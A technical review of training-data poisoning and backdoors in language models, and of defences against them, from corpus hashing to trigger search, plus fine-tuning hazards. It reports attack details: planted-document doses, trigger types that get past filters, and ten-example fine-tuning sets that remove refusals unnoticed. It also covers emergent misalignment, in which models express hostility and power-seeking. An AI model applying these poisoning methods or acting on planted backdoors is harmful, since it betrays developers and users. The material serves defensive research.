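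The smallest amount of planted text Hu and colleagues tested was 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. That is slightly more than Souly and colleagues needed to plant gibberish reliably in a model with 13 billion weights. But Hu and colleagues' model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for only 14 requests in 1,000, so the amount an attacker needs evidently depends heavily on the behaviour. They also kept the corpus at 100 billion tokens, so they did not test whether the number of documents needed for an agent backdoor stays constant as the corpus grows. Their training did not include midtraining, whose effect on planted behaviour is unknown.

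### Do larger models keep more of the planted behaviour?

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the attack was more successful on larger models in every combination where it worked at all well. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they trained models on planted text that favoured one company over a rival. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to text favouring the attacker's company. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, from a clean model of the same size when planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens.

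| Model | Before clean fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million weights | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million weights | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million weights | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million weights | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion weights | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Before fine-tuning, the planted text affected all five models about equally. Afterwards, most of the effect was gone in the two largest. The remaining differences between those two are too small to interpret with much confidence, since the test had only 20 items for each of three pairs of companies.

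The studies measure slightly different things. Hu and colleagues' models rarely issued the command before fine-tuning because they had not yet learned the format users use to talk to an agent, so we can't calculate what share of the behaviour they kept. But the final results still move in opposite directions, and the studies' ranges of sizes overlap.

One possible explanation is that clean fine-tuning data contains many ordinary questions and answers, which may erase a general preference for one company, but is unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger. However, the product preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted survived clean fine-tuning in models with up to 7 billion weights, which complicates this explanation. They found that larger models were more vulnerable to the backdoor that leaks private instructions, but found no clear relationship between model size and vulnerability to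 the other attacks.

The amount of training text may matter more. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per weight for their smallest model and only 25 for their largest. Graf and colleagues used about 40 tokens per weight for every model, so their larger models were trained on more text, including more planted text. At the lowest dose, 0.001%, the planted text grew from about 26,000 tokens for the smallest model to 520,000 for the largest, and its effect before fine-tuning grew from 3.0 points to 11.2. That fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of planted text matters more than its share of the corpus, but it doesn't explain why fine-tuning removed more of the effect from the larger models.

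To settle the question, researchers would need to plant the same behaviour using the same documents, apply the same fine-tuning and vary only the model's size. For now, developers have no good reason to assume either that a larger model will lose planted behaviour or that it will keep it.

### Poison Fountain

Some people are now openly trying to poison training data. In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain asked website owners to feed AI companies' crawlers code containing logic errors and other bugs. The project states on its website that it aims to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". One member claims that the people behind it work for major US AI companies, according to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026).

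No one appears to have shown that the project has affected a trained model. When it launched, Landymore wrote that it was unclear how many sites would take part and whether AI companies could easily filter out the material. The backdoor results are weak evidence of whether it could work, because a backdoor depends on a trigger that clean text doesn't contain, whereas faulty code has to compete with all the working code in the corpus. Dilution therefore probably offers much more protection against faulty code. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, for example, contains about 409 billion tokens of code.

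Other groups spread false statements in the hope that models will repeat them. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community on data poisoning that gained 46,000 followers within months. It also reports that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state, falsely, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries generally draw on pages the software has just retrieved, so planted text can make them false without changing the model's training data.

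## Finding and neutralising planted text

A developer can act against planted text before it enters the corpus, before or during training, or after the model is trained. The earliest controls do not require anyone to recognise the text as planted. Later defences depend on the planted text or its effects looking unusual. Researchers have tested most of these later defences only on small datasets with a high share of poisoned examples.

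### Controls on where text comes from

Some datasets are lists of links, and the material behind a link can change after the dataset's creators have checked it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* recommends publishing a cryptographic hash with each link. The developer's software computes the hash of whatever it downloads and discards anything that doesn't match. This stops all later substitutions. The maintainers of several large image datasets added hashes after the researchers warned them.

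The method also discards a lot of harmless data. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the mismatches probably came from harmless changes such as resizing. Perceptual hashes would tolerate those changes, but an attacker can alter an image to fool them.

Common Crawl distributes copies of the pages themselves, so a developer can download a fixed archive and use hashes to confirm that nobody has changed it since. This check can't detect text planted before the crawl, because that text was already in the archive when the hashes were computed.

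Wikipedia's volunteers remove most vandalism, but a snapshot can preserve a bad edit that they later revert. One remedy is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. If volunteers take an average time Δ to catch a bad edit and the snapshot takes a time T, this protects roughly

1 − Δ/T

of the articles. With Δ at 2.5 hours and T at 24 hours, that is about 90%. Another is to hold the snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. The researchers estimate that volunteers revert 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. Both remedies work less well for rarely read articles and for languages with few moderators. They also protect very little of a typical corpus, since Wikipedia is only a small part of it.

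The rest of the web is harder to protect. It has no trusted earlier version, no editor who reviews every change and no limit on how much a page can legitimately change. A list of trusted sites helps only partly, because a reputable site may publish comments from strangers. Graf and colleagues therefore suggest three controls on text that third parties add, though they did not test them:

- **Separate treatment of comments.** Extraction software could remove comments or filter them more strictly than the main text. Few pages have comments, so the loss would be small overall, but it would fall on informal writing, which quality filters already tend to remove.
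- **Flags for open pages.** A filter could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. By their count, these are at most 23% of the pages with comments.
- **Comparison of snapshots.** Software could flag comments that appeared between one crawl and the next. It would have nothing to compare for pages new to the crawler, which are common.

Website owners can also require accounts, limit how often people post and moderate comments. WordPress, a popular publishing program, runs 85% of the pages with comments, so changing its default settings could protect many sites at once.

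### Searching the corpus

Deduplication removes planted text only if the attacker repeats it closely, and it made no difference in Graf and colleagues' simulation.

Perplexity screening looks for text that a language model finds improbable. One method, ONION, uses the small model GPT-2 to score each word i in a text x:

score(i) = perplexity(x) − perplexity(x without word i).

A high score means the text becomes much more predictable without the word, so the software deletes it. This relies on the trigger looking out of place. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) tested ONION on backdoors that made models abusive. They used it to clean users' requests, not the training data. For Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, the results depended heavily on the type of trigger.

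| Trigger | Attack success without ONION | With ONION |
|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 83.5% | 29.4% |
| Ordinary sentence | 96.3% | 80.6% |
| Sentence structure | 96.3% | 86.6% |
| Writing style | 83.5% | 53.7% |

In the main experiment, which covered two models and two behaviours, the attack success rate rose in four of 16 tests. Deleting a word does little against a trigger that is a normal sentence or a way of phrasing things.

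Screening whole documents is even less sensitive. Suppose a 1,450-token page has an average loss of 3, and a stranger adds a 50-token comment with an average loss of 6. The page's average loss rises only to 3.1, and its perplexity from 20 to 22. Scoring short passages separately would reveal the comment, but it would also flag tables, poetry, code and dialects that models predict poorly.

Another approach is to look for phrases that predict a label too well. In a set of film reviews where half are labelled positive, a neutral word that appears in 100 reviews should appear in about 50 positive ones, give or take 5. If all 100 are positive, the word is worth checking, although a legitimate word such as "masterpiece" might show the same pattern. Kim and Lee point out that this filter needs labels, which pretraining text lacks. Software could instead look for phrases that occur together unusually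 often, but that would also flag ordinary pairs, such as a person's name and job or a product and its serial number.

### Clusters in a model's internal activity

Planted examples that look ordinary to a reader may still stand out inside a model trained on them. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed a method for finding them in labelled images. They first train a classifier on the suspect data. For each image i with a given label, they record the representation rᵢ, a list of numbers from one of the network's later layers. They then find the direction v in which the representations for that label vary most, and score each image by how far it lies from the average r̄ in that direction:

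score(i) = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)².

The last step is to remove the images with the highest scores and train a new classifier on the rest. The method works because the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's chosen label, so training amplifies the network's response to the trigger.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small training photographs for each of ten labels. With 250 poisoned images, the classifier mislabelled about 90% of the test images containing the trigger. After they removed the suspected images and retrained the classifier, its error rate on test images with the trigger was within one percentage point of a clean model's.

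The method requires labels and an upper limit on the number of poisoned images. It removes one and a half times that limit from every label, because the developer doesn't know which one the attacker chose. With a limit of 250 and ten labels, it removes 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 are clean. Losing that many clean images usually does little harm to an image classifier.

Rare poison is much harder to find. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if the distance between their average representations is at least

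σ √(6/ε),

where σ limits how widely each group spreads in any direction and ε is the poisoned share. At 5%, the required distance is about 11σ. For 250 documents in a billion it is about 4,900σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller distance might do, but the proof offers no reassurance for a web corpus.

The method also works less well when the poisoned data resembles the clean data. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test on sets of 800 images, each including 100 poisoned images that closely resembled the rest. The method flagged 135 images per set, but in most sets none of these were poisoned, even though the researchers had specified which label to examine.

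Activation clustering, a related technique, divides the representations for each label into two groups and treats an unusually small or compact group as suspicious. It also relies on labels and on a sizeable poisoned group. If a developer split a billion web pages in two this way, the groups would probably reflect an ordinary difference, such as that between code and prose. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of computer code, but it still works label by label, and the attacks it covers poison at least 1% of the data.

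### A million false alarms

Suppose that a corpus of one billion documents contains 250 planted ones, the number that worked at every model size Souly and colleagues tested. Suppose too that a detector catches all 250 and flags only 0.1% of clean documents. It then flags

250 + 0.001 × 999,999,750 ≈ 1,000,250 documents.

The detector's precision is 0.025%, so only about one in 4,000 flagged documents is planted. A reviewer who judged one document a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than eight years to check all the flagged documents. The false positive rate would have to be one in four million for half of the flagged documents to be planted.

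The developer could delete all the flagged documents without reading them and lose only 0.1% of the corpus. This might work even if the detector missed some planted documents. A detector that caught 60% of the 250 would leave 100, which was too few in Souly and colleagues' experiment. However, the attacker could still get 250 past the detector by planting 625, or 2,500 if it caught 90%. Deletion would also remove some kinds of clean writing more than others, because detectors of unusual text tend to flag the same kinds. And the developer would never learn whether anyone had attacked the corpus.

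A second detector with the same error rate would cut the number of clean documents on the list to about 1,000 if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Two detectors that flag odd wording will make many of the same mistakes, so a better pairing would be one of them and a check on the text's origin, such as whether it came from a comment.

### Rewriting the text

Having a model rewrite every document avoids the need to decide which ones are planted. Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested this on fine-tuning data in *Be Kind, Rewrite*. For each example, their software finds the three most similar texts in a trusted collection. It gives these to a model with 8 billion parameters as samples of safe writing and tells it to remove malicious content from the example.

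Researchers fine-tuned four models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights on data containing one of five backdoors. An attack counted as successful if the model did not refuse a harmful request containing the trigger.

| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with trusted examples | 30.7% |
| Rewriting with the safety instruction only | 40.2% |
| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0% |
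| Filtering suspicious tokens as the model writes | 49.0% |

Rewriting with trusted examples increased the total time for training and testing by 38.5%, compared with 619% for filtering tokens during generation. When Halloran and Bhatt rewrote a clean dataset and fine-tuned the models on it, average scores on seven tests of general ability did not fall.

Still, the remaining success rate of 30.7% is high, and for one model it was 44.6%. The datasets were also tiny, with 800 examples, and extreme, with half of the examples poisoned. At the reported speed, rewriting one example for every document in Olmo 3's training data would occupy one processor for about ten years, and web documents are usually much longer than chatbot requests. A large developer could afford that, but it would be a major expense.

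Another test used poison without a trigger, in a dataset of 5,000 examples of which 2% were malicious. Fine-tuning on this data raised one model's compliance with harmful requests from 2.1% to 72.0%. With rewriting, compliance rose only to 33.4%, so the defence prevented a little over half of the increase.

Rewriting is less effective against planted text that looks harmless. Graf and colleagues split web pages into paragraphs and had a small commercial model paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia. Planted gibberish survived in only about 1% of documents, but planted product claims survived in 65.3%. To get as many planted documents through as without rewriting, an attacker would need about 80 times as many with gibberish but only one and a half times as many with product claims. A faithful paraphrase should keep a page's claims, and telling the model to remove malicious content might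 not help, because praise for a car maker doesn't look malicious.

In a third type of planted text, the trigger survived paraphrasing in only 6.7% of documents, but the harmful answer that went with it survived in 70.0%. Paraphrasing would therefore break most of the links between trigger and answer that create the backdoor, but leave harmful text for other filters to catch.

### Adding harmless triggers

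Kim and Lee's own defence has the developer add more poison to the fine-tuning data. The developer chooses four meaningless triggers, pairs each with a string of random words, and puts each pair into 1% of the data. The model learns to respond oddly to these triggers and to the attacker's. Kim and Lee found that the two sets of triggers changed the model's internal activity in partly overlapping ways, so training that suppresses the developer's triggers can also weaken the attacker's.

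The developer then fine-tunes the model again on 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand. For each request x with a good answer y, the software also makes a version x′ containing one of the developer's triggers, with the nonsense answer y′. The loss is

L = −log p(y | x) − λ log σ(p(y | x′) / p(y′ | x′)),

where σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and λ, set to 0.1, controls the weight of the second part. The first part keeps the model good at ordinary requests. The second rewards it for giving the good answer even when the trigger is present.

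In the main experiment, the attacks succeeded 36–96% of the time without a defence and at most 3.7% of the time with this one. The defence worked against triggers based on sentence structure and style, which ONION had failed to stop. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 128 clean examples left most of the backdoors largely intact.

The defence makes models worse at following instructions. Qwen3-8B followed 90.4% of instructions correctly when trained on clean data, and between 76.6% and 88.9% after poisoning and defence. Kim and Lee emphasise that the defence reduced instruction-following only slightly compared with the poisoned model, but a developer would care more about the comparison with a clean one.

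The defence also depends on how many triggers the developer uses. On a smaller model, the attacks succeeded at most 0.5% of the time when the developer used four triggers, but 39–97% of the time with six. Kim and Lee suggest that too many triggers teach the model to respond specially to anything odd. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't easily check whether they have chosen the right number. All of these tests involved a single attacker who had poisoned 20% of a 52,000-example dataset, a far larger share than an outsider could expect to poison in a web corpus.

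### Tracing behaviour to its source

After a model produces a bad output, data attribution can help find the training examples responsible. One common approach compares gradients. An example's gradient is the direction in which training on it would push the model's weights. If a training example and the bad output have similar gradients, the example may have helped cause the output.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test of an attribution method on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them poisoned. The method identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision, starting from a prompt that triggered the backdoor. It uses the model's internal representations as well as gradients. Methods that used only gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. The developer must already have a triggering prompt, so attribution is more useful for investigating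 an incident than for screening a new corpus.

The amount of computing required is becoming manageable. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight processors. At that rate, Olmo 3's 3.87 billion documents would take about a day and a half on 1,024 processors, or longer if web documents take more time than fine-tuning examples.

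Accuracy is the bigger obstacle. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could distinguish insecure code, which can make a model trained on it misbehave more generally, from similar secure code. They did not test planted triggers. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a secure one 60.4% of the time for one model and 86.5% for another, where guessing would give 50%. Even if a detector of planted text matched the better figure, an average of 13.5% of clean documents would score higher than a planted one, or 135 million documents in a corpus of a billion.

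Deleting the examples with the highest scores may not fix the model either. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which estimates of an example's influence corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed the example or changed its weight. The developer has to retrain the model, or at least a smaller one, to find out whether the deletion worked.

### Checking the finished model

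Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data and has to look for backdoors in the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner based on three signs that distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. According to AI News, the scanner uses poisoned models' tendency to memorise their training data and the internal signals that appear when they process a trigger. Microsoft aimed to recover triggers with few false alarms and without assuming what they are.

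Memorised text may reveal little about a backdoor when the trigger is a subject rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsession with a fictional series. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have set it off.

The largest public test of trigger recovery is *ToxScreen*, for which Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to worry about but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Their most successful method inserted about 24,000 candidate tokens, one at a time, into about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The planted trigger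 ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Gradient-based searches never found the trigger.

That success rate is higher than a real defender could expect, because the researchers included the planted trigger among the candidates and inserted it in the right position. A defender might not think to test the trigger, especially if it is a long phrase.

False alarms were common in some models. In one model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of randomly chosen tokens changed an "unsafe" label to "safe", so ranking first did not show that the trigger had been planted. In another, the trigger ranked 345th, behind hundreds of tokens that happened to stop the model from refusing. To reduce false alarms, Hughes and colleagues also measured how each candidate affected the weights involved in the behaviour. Planted triggers had a distinctive effect,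 and a cut-off based on it removed most of the false alarms while keeping nearly all the triggers.

A backdoor tied to a meaning can be easier to notice than its designer intended. In one model, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated a backdoor designed for Joe Biden's name, in some cases 97% of the time. A tester who tried the names of prominent politicians would have found the backdoor even without trying Biden's.

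Backdoors also shifted scores on a truthfulness test by up to 10%, while average general ability changed by no more than about 2.5%. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning sign. But they measured the shifts against a clean model fine-tuned in the same way, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have.

A model's internal activity gives a clearer signal once someone knows the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), features in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights separated prompts with known triggers from other prompts almost perfectly. The features that detected a trigger did not always control the response to it, so switching them off might leave the backdoor working.

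### The gap between the tests and pretraining

Researchers have tested only the simplest defences on anything like a real pretraining corpus. Hashes are already used for large image datasets, and Graf and colleagues ran Olmo 3's extraction software, deduplication and quality filters on real Common Crawl pages. Those filters removed most of the pages but did not single out the planted text. The more specialised defences worked on much smaller datasets, where poison was thousands of times more common than 250 documents in a billion (0.000025%).

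| Defence | What researchers tested it on | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures (Tran and colleagues) | Image classifier, about 50,000 images | 5% of one label |
| Rewriting with trusted examples (Halloran and Bhatt) | Fine-tuning on 800 examples | 50% |
| Harmless triggers (Kim and Lee) | Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples | 20% |
| Attribution (*Where Did It Go Wrong?*) | Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples | 5% |
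| Trigger search (Hughes and colleagues) | Fine-tuned models with up to 70 billion weights | 1–10%, mostly 10% |

A closer test would plant a few hundred documents in a web corpus, apply a defence, and train one model from scratch on the defended corpus and another on the original. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with up to 13 billion weights, so such an experiment is feasible up to that size.

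## Screening fine-tuning data

Unlike a web corpus, a fine-tuning dataset is often small enough to read. At one example a minute, a reviewer could read 10,000 examples in about four weeks of full-time work.

A dataset that small can still undo much of a model's safety training. Safety training seems to change mainly how an answer begins, so a little more training can be enough to change the opening words again. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at first refused to help plan a bank robbery, but supplied a plan after training on 1,600 everyday requests and answers. It still refused after the same amount of training on school mathematics problems, although a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with either dataset.

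### Ordinary data that weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. They then sent the models 330 requests that the developers' policies prohibit, and GPT-4 graded the answers for harmfulness. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on Alpaca, and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it rose from under 1% to 16.1% after Alpaca and 12.1% after Dolly. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the effect.

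Deliberate attacks did far more damage. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. Three standard moderation tools flagged only 17–27% of the answers in a larger set of such examples, although GPT-4 flagged all of them when given a written policy to apply. A different set of ten examples contained no harmful content and only trained the model to put obedience first. None of the tools, including GPT-4, flagged it, but the rate rose to 87.3%.

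Cao and colleagues tested harmless data on a much larger scale, with 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models that had 8 billion to 32 billion weights. They counted a version's refusals as weakened if its compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions. The main experiment used a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 versions trained on it, Dolly in 18 of 21 and a set of coding requests in 15 of 21. Medical exam questions never weakened refusals, and mathematics problems did so in only one of the seven models. Training all the weights weakened refusals more than training only the added ones.

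The random seed also affects compliance. Versions that differed only in seed had compliance rates up to 26 points apart, with a median gap of 5. A team that fine-tunes once and finds refusals intact may get a different result when it repeats the run.

The researchers also looked for what had changed inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model. They then applied the same probe to the fine-tuned versions and measured how far apart its scores for the two groups were:

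d′ = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless requests) / standard deviation within the groups.

At the end of the user's request, d′ was almost the same as in the original model, even in a version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, it fell to a median of 38% of its original value where refusals had weakened, compared with 87% where they had not. So the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the experiment doesn't prove that the drop just before the answer caused the compliance.

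This is useful to developers, because a monitor that reads the first position should keep working after fine-tuning. The monitor would be less accurate in practice than in the main test, where the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets with different styles. On requests from other sources, the probe was weaker even in the original models, and versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation.

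### Ranking examples by their effect

Since the text of an example doesn't reveal this kind of damage, He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, scored examples by how they would change the model. If g(z) is the gradient for example z, one small training step of size η on z lowers the loss on another example z′ by approximately

η g(z) · g(z′).

An example is therefore suspicious if it pushes the weights in the same direction as compliance with harmful requests. He and colleagues took ten harmful requests and averaged the gradients for compliant answers (g_harm) and for safe answers to the same requests (g_safe). Each candidate's score is

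score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe.

They used only the first ten tokens of each answer, where a refusal usually appears. Without the second term, the lowest-scoring Alpaca examples did as much damage as the highest-scoring ones.

The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a fully harmful answer after training on 100 examples from each dataset. Before training, it never did.

| Examples used | Alpaca | Dolly | School mathematics |
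|---|---|---|---|
| 100 highest-scoring | 66.5% | 53.3% | 53.4% |
| 100 random | 13.0% | 8.2% | 41.0% |
| 100 lowest-scoring | 3.8% | 17.5% | 19.4% |

The 100 Alpaca examples ranked most dangerous did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones (65.8%). But the Dolly examples ranked safest did more damage than a random selection, so the ranking identifies dangerous examples more reliably than safe ones.

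It is unclear how much safe selection reduces task performance. Training on random mathematics examples raised the model's accuracy on such problems from 18.4% to 21.0%, while training on the lowest-scoring ones raised it only to 19.2%. He et al. regard these accuracies as similar, and with 500 test questions the difference could easily be due to chance. It could also mean that safe selection removed most of the benefit of training.

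A variant that needs less compute compares the model's internal representations of examples instead of gradients. It did slightly better on Alpaca, but on mathematics its ranking was reversed. Fine-tuning on the examples it ranked as most harmful led to harmful answers 18.3% of the time, compared with 47.3% for those it ranked as least harmful.

Many of the high-scoring examples were lists or calculations. When the researchers reformatted random answers as lists, the rate of harmful answers rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. However, Cao and colleagues found that mathematics problems were among the safest data for most of their newer models. The two studies used different models and training settings, so a rule such as deleting all lists and mathematics may not work in other settings. The scores transfer somewhat better. Examples that the variant that needs less computation selected using Llama-2-7B-Chat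 also did more damage than random ones in three other models, though the gap was smaller in the models from other families.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines the conditions under which training a model to answer harmless requests it at first refuses also weakens its refusal of harmful ones. A team can easily find the harmless requests that the model refuses by running the original model on the whole dataset before training.

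#### Selection by trial fine-tuning

Gradient scores describe only the first training step. Bilevel selection, the approach behind a method called SEAL, tries to account for the whole run. It gives each example i a weight wᵢ and solves two problems, one inside the other:

choose w to minimise L_safe(θ*(w)), where θ*(w) minimises Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(zᵢ; θ).

The inner problem is ordinary fine-tuning on the weighted data, with ℓ as the loss on one example. The outer problem adjusts the weights so that the resulting model does well on a trusted set of safe answers. The developer then fine-tunes on the examples with the highest weights. This takes much more computing than scoring each example once, and it protects only against harms that the trusted set covers. The outer problem also has no term for the customer's task, so it may discard examples that the customer paid for. Comparing the result with a model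 trained on a random subset of the same size would show how much this hurts performance on the task.

*Robustifying Safety-Aligned LLMs through Clean Data Curation*, from 2024, instead revises text to lower its perplexity while trying to keep its quality. The idea is that harmful material tends to be hard for a safety-trained model to predict. However, He and colleagues' results suggest that bulleted lists of, for example, holiday ideas can weaken refusals, even though such lists are highly predictable. Specialist terms are often hard to predict, so a team that buys legal or medical data should check that the revision leaves them intact.

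#### Adding safety examples

The simplest protection is to mix in harmful requests paired with refusals. Qi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Fine-tuning data | Before fine-tuning | After, without safety examples | After, with safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 23.0% (100 added) |
| 10 examples of obedience | 0% | 87.3% | 13.0% (10 added) |
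| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 19.7% (500 added) |

The additions improved safety every time but never restored it to the original model's level. For Alpaca, doubling the number to 1,000 gave no further improvement (22.1%). Qi and colleagues did not measure how the mixture affected performance on ordinary tasks.

Training a model on stock refusals can cause false refusals. For example, the model may decline to say where to shoot a good photo because the request contains the word "shoot". Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trace this to the refusal statements themselves, which teach the model to rely on superficial cues. Training only on the reasons for declining reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level. Buyers of safety data should therefore check how the answers are worded as well as how many there are.

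### When narrow bad data spreads

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training data to unrelated subjects. It differs from the loss of refusals, which makes a model more compliant. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models began to express hostility to humans and a wish for power in conversations unrelated to programming.

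According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), misaligned answers made up 20% of the responses to eight selected questions but only 6% of the responses to 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The lower figure better indicates how common the behaviour was. The effect largely disappeared when the same insecure code was presented as material for a security course. Because the code was equally insecure in both datasets, a filter that scanned only for security flaws would treat them alike.

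This control suggests that a model may treat the training examples as evidence about what sort of author writes them, and an author who secretly supplies faulty code is probably malicious in other ways. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity, already in the model before fine-tuning, whose effects fit this explanation. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers. Even so, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as contested, because supporters of rival explanations have tested them on different data and models.

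The effect is also less universal than early reports suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed it with only one of two random seeds. A firm size threshold is unlikely, because according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), one of the two models in which Betley and colleagues saw the strongest effects has 32 billion weights.

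Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training and found that misalignment appeared late, usually after the models had nearly mastered the task. Stopping training before it appeared preserved 93% of the task learning on average and 75% in the worst case. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

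The task behind these figures was writing insecure code, so a company that unknowingly buys faulty code and stops training early would avoid a hostile model but still get one that writes insecure software. "Before it appeared" also means only that the difference from a model trained on secure code was not yet statistically significant, so the two may still have differed. Early stopping may also come too late to preserve refusals. In the runs where Cao and colleagues saw refusals weaken, compliance eventually rose by 22 points, and 9 of those points came in the first eighth of training.

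Removing the bad examples is better, but it requires a reviewer who can recognise them. Incorrect medical advice can also cause emergent misalignment, and few general reviewers would spot it. The persona study found that spreading a fixed number of bad examples across more subjects made the broad misbehaviour worse instead of diluting it, so a low error rate in each part of a dataset does not necessarily make it safe. Automatic tracing helps only partly. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that models broadly agreed on which examples were harmful, but the most influential ones differed between model families and sizes. A seller who uses one model to list dangerous examples may therefore miss those that most affect the buyer's model.

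### Traits that pass between related models

Fine-tuning data written by another model can pass on that model's traits, a hazard that Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. They gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain sequence, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy became fond of owls too. Worse traits can spread the same way. Schreiber and Goldstein cite the study as evidence that misalignment spreads when one model trains on another's output.

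The transfer depended on the two models sharing a starting point, and a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. For any input, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

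Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the input is about. Imitating the teacher's number sequences therefore tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's, which can transfer the trait. The calculation doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer strongly. The argument would fail if the student started from different weights, because Δ would not have the same meaning for it.

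A content filter can't detect this because no individual sequence mentions owls. The signal lies in slight statistical preferences across thousands of outputs, and it affects only a model with matching weights. A human reader, a toxicity classifier and a stronger model with a written policy would all miss it. The practical check is to find out which model wrote the data, whether it behaves well, and whether it shares a base with the model the team is training. Using a generator with a different base avoids this hidden transfer, but visibly bad content can still do harm.

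### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints

A seller, or someone who has tampered with the seller's files, may also plant a backdoor. Halloran and Bhatt trace this concern to 2023 work by Wan and colleagues, among others, who reliably made a trigger produce harmful responses by poisoning a small fraction of a fine-tuning dataset. Halloran and Bhatt also describe a later experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the share of negative responses on a chosen subject from zero to 40%.

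In a dataset of 50,000 examples, 0.1% is 50 examples. A random sample of 1,000 would miss all 50 about 36% of the time, and a reviewer who found one might mistake it for an ordinary bad answer. One person would need about five months to read the whole dataset.

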